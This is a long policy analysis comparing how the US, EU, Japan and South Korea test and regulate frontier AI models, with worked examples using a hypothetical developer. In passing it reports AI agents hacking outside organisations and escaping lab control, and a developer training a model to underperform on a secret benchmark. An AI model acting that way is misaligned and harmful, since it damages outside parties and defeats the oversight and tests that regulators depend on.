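The benchmark is harder to publish. If Corvane knew the tasks, it could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the designation. If it knew the threshold, it could aim for a score just below it. Some tasks may also involve unfixed software flaws. A published list of attacks that a model can carry out might well help an attacker, whereas the car crash test results that the government publishes do not teach anyone how to cause a crash.

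Secrecy does not remove the security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A thief would also gain more from a single break-in as the agencies collect more.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark's tasks and threshold secret, but little reason to withhold almost anything else about the testing. It could publish how many models it had examined, how long each examination took and how many developers had refused. Britain's institute publishes broad trends in cyber capability without giving attack instructions, and the US centre did something similar with DeepSeek.

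### The centre in late 2026

By November 2026 the US centre was publishing nothing. It had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News. The United States had also stayed out of the third joint test by the international network of institutes.

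The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. If it had spent two years' funding only on its 40 evaluations, each would have cost about $500,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for AAL-1, their most basic level of audit, though the comparison is rough because the centre's tests are not audits. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers have some reason to want a competent tester, since approval from a weak one would reassure few customers.

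The centre also lacks a permanent director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took the post and lost it after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Developers choose whether to share unreleased models with the centre, so it needs people they know and trust, and frequent changes of director make those relationships harder to build.

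Its latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's order of 29 September, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name alone does not limit the centre to more powerful systems.

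A change in whom the centre answers to may be more important. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that the arrangement exists, but there is little evidence about what the staff report or whether anyone can change their findings.

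Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress results that embarrass the AI industry. Supporters answer that a tiny division of a standards agency is easy to ignore, and that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. The supporters' argument has some merit. If the centre found that Corvane-5 could attack hospital networks, reporting directly to the White House would get a warning to the hospitals much faster than sending a memo through NIST and the Commerce Department. Britain moved its own institute closer to the Prime Minister in July 2026.

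The main problem is that the reporting line is informal. If it were formal, Congress could ask who received a finding and what they did with it, but an informal line may leave no record. The halt to publication makes this worse, because outsiders cannot compare the centre's reports from before and after the change to see whether they have become gentler. The White House could address these problems and keep the advantages of closeness by putting the arrangement in writing and letting the centre publish its reports on released models again.

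### The Super Intelligence Force and the science advisers

Trump announced a coordination body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It is to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It will also deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* names its four leaders:

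- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator
- Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

The Super Intelligence Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The Force can take a dispute to the president, who can settle it, whereas the minister who chairs India's AIGEG cannot overrule other ministries.

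The commerce secretary is not among the four leaders, even though his department contains the testing centre. Security officials hold two of the four posts, which fits the NSA's role in the June order. The FTC chairman is an unusual choice for a coordination group because his agency can take companies to court. India, by contrast, kept its regulators off the AIGEG.

Trump did not explain what powers the Force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. In November the White House said he had formally established it. Like its Indian and British counterparts, the Force has to both promote AI and protect people from it, and its announced purpose puts American leadership first.

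Trump has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI. The council has advised presidents on many subjects, so on AI it acts as an expert committee for a single task, unlike India's TPEC, which is a standing body. It can recommend, for example, that the government test models for biological as well as cyber dangers, but it cannot make an agency do so. Its advice would be more useful if the council could see the classified results, and easier to trust if the White House published a version that omitted them.

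### The September pact

The companies had already promised to check themselves. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has an agreement with the US centre, was not among the signatories. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

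- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
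- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement. It is sensible and could catch things that a technical institute would miss. Corvane, for instance, once had a secret in-house model and a manager who deleted an incident log. Because the accord covers training as well as deployment, Corvane's internal team would have a reason to look at the model, and its board committee could ask what happened to the log.

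But a bank also has a supervisor who can demand its records and punish it. The accord creates no government inspector or new legal requirements. Presumably Corvane would choose and pay its external auditor, which would create the same conflict of interest as when rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also vague, because an evaluation can be much narrower than an audit.

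Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

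The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce part of the accord, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers. It could sue a developer that advertised independent audits when it had none, but it would find it much harder to pursue one that said nothing about its audits.

### The bills in Congress

The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write these measures into law. Congress already had proposals for compulsory testing. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2025, would require evaluations of certain AI systems before deployment. It mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and would do less about a model that can attack a bank. It could let auditors examine the Corvane lending model that wrongly refused people loans.

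A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to the US centre's work. It covers transparency, frameworks for assessing models and security testing of frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2026, members of Congress also introduced a bill to require kill switches for shutting down models in an emergency.

The proposed duty to test models before deployment would help only if evaluators had adequate access to them, and a kill switch only if somebody knew when to use it. Congress would have to decide whether the NSA, the US centre or a private auditor should do the testing, and what the government could do if a developer ignored the results.

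## European Union: the AI Office, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel

The EU already has most of the compulsory powers over AI developers that the US Congress is still debating. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand a developer's documents, test its models, order it to withdraw a model, and fine it. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent requests for information, but there was no public record of a compelled evaluation, an order or a fine.

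### Four bodies under one law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's formal title, divides the work among four bodies.

| Body | Members | Appointment | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Commission staff | The Commission hires them | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models and for some systems built on them |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Each government names its own, for three years, renewable once | Coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission |
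| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | The Commission selects them for 24 months, renewable | Advises the Office and national authorities, and can raise an alert about a model |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, start-ups, civil society and academics, plus EU agencies and standards bodies | The Commission appoints them for two years | Represents interested parties |

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, so any fine would be a Commission decision. However, an EU law assigns the Office's duties, so no commissioner could end them by internal instruction. Like its counterparts elsewhere, the Office also promotes the technology. The Commission lists six units in the Office, only one of which is for AI safety, and also asks it to foster "trustworthy AI" businesses.

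Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. South Korea's law uses a compute threshold too.

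The Board resembles India's AIGEG but coordinates countries instead of ministries. A member state's representative chairs it, and the Office provides its secretariat and attends without a vote. The Commission must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation. Its harder task is to get 27 sets of national authorities to apply the rest of the Act consistently. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for AI supervision, but only eight had told the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

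On 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began, the Commission appointed both the panel and the forum, as its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced. The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and 11 of the 60 members come from outside the EU, Norway and Iceland. According to the Commission, most members work in universities and all serve in a personal capacity.

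The Act requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Forum members don't have to be independent, because their job is to represent particular interests. This arrangement is better than India's, where industry associations hold half the seats on the only expert committee. In the EU, companies can tell the forum what a rule would cost without also voting on whether a model is dangerous.

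The independence rule does not make clear whether people who test models for AI developers count as independent. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI. Both organisations have tested models for developers. Neither is a provider under the Act, but both have reason to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. Excluding everyone in that position would have left the panel with few people who have tested an unreleased model. Publishing members' declarations of interests is a reasonable compromise, provided members stand aside when a case involves a company they work with.

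### From an alert to an order

Suppose some panel members suspect that Corvane-5, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, can help people attack hospital networks in several countries. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to start by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at Corvane.

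A simple majority of the panel has to approve the alert. Members can first seek evidence if one third of the panel, or 20 experts, support doing so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. They cannot compel Corvane to answer, but they can ask the Commission to send it a request. The Commission does not have to act on the alert. It may do so after informing the Board, and it may also open a case without an alert.

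Under Article 91, the Commission can then request the documents that the Act requires Corvane to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether Corvane is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. This power could expose the missing safety sign-off for Corvane-4, but officials would have to think to ask for the release records, and Corvane would choose which documents to send.

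Under Article 92, the Commission can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after an alert. The article allows it to appoint independent experts, who may come from the panel, and to demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover a version of Corvane-5 without safeguards, which the British institute could only ask for. The European Union has since adopted more detailed procedures for these evaluations and for fines.

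Under Article 93, the Commission can require Corvane to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission takes any of these measures, the two sides may hold a "structured dialogue", in which Corvane can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

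Corvane has a right to be heard under Article 94, which uses a procedure from EU product law. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission could use that exception in the earlier British example, where a dangerous model was due out after a weekend. It would still need a case that could withstand a court challenge, which would be very difficult to prepare over a weekend without prior access to the model.

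### A fine for Corvane

If Corvane refused to let the Office test Corvane-5, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission would have to show that Corvane acted intentionally or negligently.

Corvane's turnover last year was €4 billion, so the maximum is:

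3% × €4,000,000,000 = €120,000,000

For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

The Act sets no scale of fines below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made. If it set the fine at 1% of turnover, Corvane would owe €40 million. Corvane would see the preliminary findings and could reply before the decision. It could then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

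This might not be enough to make Corvane cooperate. If the company expects a bad test result to delay Corvane-5 by three months, and the model would earn €50 million a month, cooperation would cost it €150 million, which is more than the maximum fine. The Commission's power to take the model off the market is a more effective threat, because Corvane would lose the model's European sales for as long as the order lasted.

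Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a maximum fine of 7% of turnover. That rate applies to AI practices that the Act prohibits outright, not to breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act days before the enforcement powers began. It did not change the powers over models, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending and medical devices. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

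| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
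| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include AI in critical infrastructure, in regulated products and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that banks or police forces provide.

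For these systems, the Office gained the power to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the national police if a company obstructs it. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. Corvane, with turnover of about €11 million a day, could be charged up to about €550,000 a day.

The inspection powers have two limits. They cover only premises in the EU, so officials could not enter Corvane's headquarters in California to recover the incident log that its manager deleted. They also apply only to AI systems, such as a Corvane chatbot, and the Act provides no equivalent inspections or daily penalties for the models themselves. In practice the two are hard to separate, because officials examining the chatbot would need to know a good deal about the model that runs it. But a company that used its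 most worrying model only inside its own laboratory could argue that the inspectors had no authority there.

### Who reports an incident, and how soon

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. A company's duty to report depends on whether it is responsible for a general-purpose model or a high-risk system.

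Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. Those deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act.

Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents under Article 73, normally to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. This authority is the national body that enforces product safety rules or, for banks, the financial supervisor. The Act itself sets the reporting deadlines.

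| Type of incident | Models: initial report under the code | High-risk systems: report under Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

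Under the code, the time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then updates the Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The cybersecurity row probably shows the most important difference. If an AI agent broke into another company's server and copied a few files, without causing any deaths or infrastructure failures, it would be debatable whether the Act's definition covered the incident. The code removes much of that doubt, but only for companies that signed it, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. The 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company outside the code could claim that three weeks was not an undue delay, and the Office would have to prove otherwise.

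The reporting route depends on who provides the lending system. Suppose a bank in Milan builds its own system on Corvane's model, and the system turns down applicants because of their foreign surnames. The bank is the provider of a high-risk system and reports to the Italian financial supervisor within 15 days. If Corvane had sold the bank a finished lending tool, it would report to the AI Office under the 2026 amendments, and the Office would pass the information to a national authority.

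Neither report is due yet. The amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself, so lending tools will not fall under the article until December 2027. Until then, only the reports on models work in practice. At least one company seems to have sent one, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU, under the Act, of a summer incident in which an agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

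On paper, the AI Office can therefore receive a report, investigate it and see that the problem is fixed. None of the institutes in India, Britain and the United States has all three powers.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv reported that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. He found the Office well prepared.

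The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the amended rules for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request, so the title may not protect a developer that fails to respond.

In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A threat at a press briefing takes little effort, but this one at least showed developers that the Commission considered the power usable.

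Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but did not name the companies.

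The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It does not appear to have issued a qualified alert afterwards, at least publicly. An alert would have added little by then, because the Office was already asking questions.

The Act's scope could stop the Commission from going further. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in the coverage think this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, not to an agent escaping from a laboratory. The Commission has a better argument if the same model was already on the market. Its developer would then have a duty to manage the model's risks, and an escape during testing would be evidence of how well it did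 so.

The same exemption makes access before release uncertain. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act does not clearly give it this power, and a developer with an unreleased model would probably contest it. The British institute may get more access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements than the Office can compel.

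### Can the Office use its powers?

The Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, according to Virkkunen, most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and that requests for information and access would become mandatory in August.

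Her reply partly answers the critics. In 2025 Transformer counted more than 100 responsibilities for an office of about 125 people. The Office planned to hire 35 more by the end of that year, which would have brought it to about 160, so it seems to have fallen well short of its target. It did recruit well-regarded researchers, including one from the British institute. But at the time it had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had failed to fill the adviser post despite "dozens of applications". The Office has since appointed an adviser.

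The Office has the legal power that the British institute lacks, but its safety unit is less than half the size of the institute's technical staff and also has to handle legal cases. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. If OpenAI's notification arrived after the post, reading it faster would not have helped much, but more investigators might have helped the Office check whether OpenAI's account was complete.

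A small office is suited to requesting information, because the company prepares most of the answer, but not to running evaluations. For those, the Office would need computing power, secure premises and specialists in fields such as virology within weeks of a model's release.

In 2025 the Commission invited contractors to bid for about €9 million of technical assistance work on AI safety, divided into six lots. Five lots covered types of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The sixth covered software for testing AI agents. The total is about an eighth of what the British institute receives in a year.

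Contractors can provide specialists, such as a virologist, whom the Commission could not keep busy all year. They also let the Office take part in wider work, such as the joint tests run by the international network of institutes, without building every test itself. But few companies do this work, and one that tests Corvane-5 for the Office may want Corvane as a client a few months later. The Office also tends to lose the contractor's knowledge when the contract ends. It needs its own staff who can tell a good test from a poor one, so that they find the weak points before Corvane's lawyers do.

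The EU's legislators also seem concerned about the AI Office's resources. In the 2026 amendments, they wrote that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", and in the preamble they called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. They named no figure, leaving the amount to the ordinary budget negotiations. The amendments let the Office recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but this helps only after it has won a case.

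Virkkunen's figures would be more reassuring if the Commission also published how many of the safety unit's 40 staff can run an evaluation and how long an evaluation would take. A first compulsory test of a model would be better evidence of the unit's ability than either number, even if the model passed.

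## Japan and South Korea: coordination bodies set up by law

Japan and South Korea set up their AI coordination bodies by law, while India created its group by administrative order. Japan's law gives the state no way to punish an AI company. South Korea's law puts safety duties on developers of the largest models, but its size threshold excludes many very capable models, and the highest fine is only about $20,000.

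### Japan's strategic headquarters

Japan's AI Promotion Act took effect in part on 4 June 2025 and in full on 1 September, according to the OECD. The Act establishes an AI Strategic Headquarters under the cabinet (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The Prime Minister chairs it. The Chief Cabinet Secretary, who coordinates the government's work, and the Minister for AI Strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. The Act reserves no seats for companies, academics or regulators, and does not create an expert committee.

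The headquarters' main job is to draft an AI Basic Plan, which must set out the government's policy on AI and the measures it will take. The Prime Minister submits the draft to the cabinet and must publish the plan promptly once the cabinet approves it. The cabinet is hardly an independent check, because it has the same members as the headquarters, but ministers will find it awkward to ignore a plan they have agreed to twice.

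The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents, opinions and explanations. It can also ask anyone else, including a company, if it considers this "particularly necessary". The Act sets no penalty for refusing, but this matters little within the government because Japan's prime minister can dismiss ministers.

### If a company refuses in Japan

Article 16 requires the government to analyse cases where improper uses or methods of AI have infringed people's rights and interests. The government can then give companies guidance and advice, or take "other necessary measures".

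Suppose a recruitment agency in Osaka ranks job applicants with a model from Corvane, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, and the model marks down people who took time off to raise children. Officials could collect complaints, look for the pattern, advise the agency to stop using the rankings, and ask Corvane for its test results. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures, but if Corvane refused, the Act would not let officials fine it, search its offices or take the model off the market. They would have to rely on other laws, such as employment or personal data law. They could perhaps also name Corvane publicly, if that counts as one of the "other necessary measures".

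Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* attributes the government's approach to a philosophy of "agile governance", which holds that rigid rules made in advance soon become obsolete in a field like AI and may hinder innovation. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a power to demand records, which would stay just as useful as models change. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and make any necessary changes, but sets no date for the review.

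### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan's government set up its technical institute in February 2024, more than a year before the Act, which does not mention the institute. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy and industry ministry. In September 2024 the institute published two guides for companies, one on what to examine when evaluating the safety of an AI system and one on red-teaming.

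Guides suit a system that relies on companies to check themselves. A Japanese hospital that wants to buy a chatbot could use them to decide what to ask the supplier. But neither the guides nor the Act gives the institute access to a model. If Corvane declined to share an unreleased model, the Japanese institute would be in the same position as the British one.

The Act affects the institute indirectly. The headquarters can ask public agencies, including the institute's host, for material, so the Prime Minister's officials have a formal way to request the institute's findings. But the Act does not protect the institute's existence or independence.

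### South Korea's council

South Korea has set up two national AI committees since 2024. In July 2024 the cabinet approved a regulation creating the first, with President Yoon Suk Yeol as chair and about 45 members (The Asia Business Daily, *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*). In September 2025 the government of the next president, Lee Jae Myung, replaced it with a new body, also by regulation. MLex (2025) described the change as a shift from an industry-centred model to a broader strategy that included security and governance.

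The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the new body a statutory basis. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024 with provisions for the old committee. At the end of 2025 it amended those provisions to rename the committee and expand its membership and mandate, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The body's official English name is now the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

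South Korea's Act covers all three kinds of oversight body. The article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) include the council, its expert standing committees and the AI Safety Institute. One article deals with when members must withdraw from a matter and when others may challenge their participation. India's expert committee could benefit from a similar rule because it includes industry members.

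So far the council has mostly worked on promoting AI. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The council drew up the first draft in three months, holding about 100 meetings of its eight subcommittees, six task forces and other groups, and a two-day debate. The plan's twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, defence, culture and the reform of AI regulation, but none has safety in its name.

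A separate group of AI officers, one of vice-minister rank from each ministry, also discussed the draft. The president's senior secretary for AI chairs the group. It gives the council a way to follow up with individual ministries that a yearly meeting of ministers would not, because each officer can be asked why their ministry has missed a target.

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the Act passed. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Article 12 of the Act now gives it the legal basis that its Japanese counterpart lacks. But the Ministry of Science and ICT, not the institute, has the power to investigate companies, so the institute can test an unwilling company's model only if the ministry obtains it first.

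### Three conditions for the safety duty

Article 32 of the Act requires developers of certain very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. According to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a comment from a software industry association on a draft rule, the duty applies only if a model meets all three of these conditions:

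- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations in total
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

The threshold is a total of 10²⁶ operations, although the Stimson Center describes it as a number of operations per second. A slow computer could reach it by running for long enough. Suppose Corvane has 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and would reach the threshold in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

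The total for a given model depends mainly on its size and on how much text it learns from. A common rule of thumb is six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. If Corvane-5 has 500 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens, the first stage of training takes:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

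Later training, in which the model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, adds 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is 10% short of the threshold, so the duty does not apply. All three conditions must be met, so the duty would not apply even if tests showed that Corvane-5 could attack hospital networks. Corvane-5 would be well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The draft rule, on which BSA commented in August 2026, would count all calculations related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning. But a company could exclude any that did not materially improve the model's performance. If Corvane-5 had used 1.1 × 10²⁶ calculations, and Corvane persuaded the ministry that 1.5 × 10²⁵ of them went into a failed experiment, the total would drop to 9.5 × 10²⁵ and the duty would no longer apply.

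### Which models the threshold reaches

Anthropic has provided the best evidence of how much the threshold misses. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably less, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figures include the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic counted operations in roughly the same way as the Korean draft.

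Most Claude models of 2026 are therefore probably outside the Korean safety duty, however capable they are, but the largest may be covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more compute. This is a sensible guess, since Anthropic did not give a figure for each model.

Other companies' largest models are more likely to qualify. The highest estimate on Our World in Data, which publishes figures from the research group Epoch AI, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high, so these could be too. But GPT-6 Astra would still be over the threshold even if Epoch's estimate were nine times too high.

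| Model | Training calculations | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Meets the Korean compute condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corvane-5 (hypothetical) | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Depends on the model | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 9.4 × 10²⁶, estimated | Yes | Yes |

The duty therefore seems to fall on a few foreign companies, and it depends more on how they trained their models than on what the models can do. A developer that gets the same ability from half the calculations can escape the duty without making its model safer.

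Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some highly capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The proposal deserves to be taken seriously because companies rarely ask for rules that would burden them most.

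If the ministry relied on public information, it would also often not know which companies to ask. Developers usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, and Epoch has no figure for about half of the models it considers notable, including many of the newest. A threshold is still useful as a first filter, because a developer can calculate its total before a model is finished, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a working model and skilled testers. The AI Safety Institute could then examine capable models below the threshold, if it had access to them.

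### Orders, fines and the grace period

The Act also regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in sensitive areas. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists the assessment of school pupils as one such area. These rules depend on a system's use rather than its size, so an exam-marking service built on a sufficiently large model could face both sets of rules.

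If a company breaks the high-impact rules, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem and can fine it up to 30 million won only if it ignores the order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users or markets in South Korea, according to Cooley (2026). Some of those without an office there must appoint a local representative.

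Corvane has an annual turnover of €4 billion, so it would earn back a Korean fine of 30 million won in two or three minutes. The maximum EU fine for a comparable breach would be €120 million. No sensible developer would delay a model by a day to avoid the Korean fine, so the ministry's power to give orders matters much more. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* reports that the ministry can investigate on site, demand data and order a company to suspend a service that it considers a safety threat.

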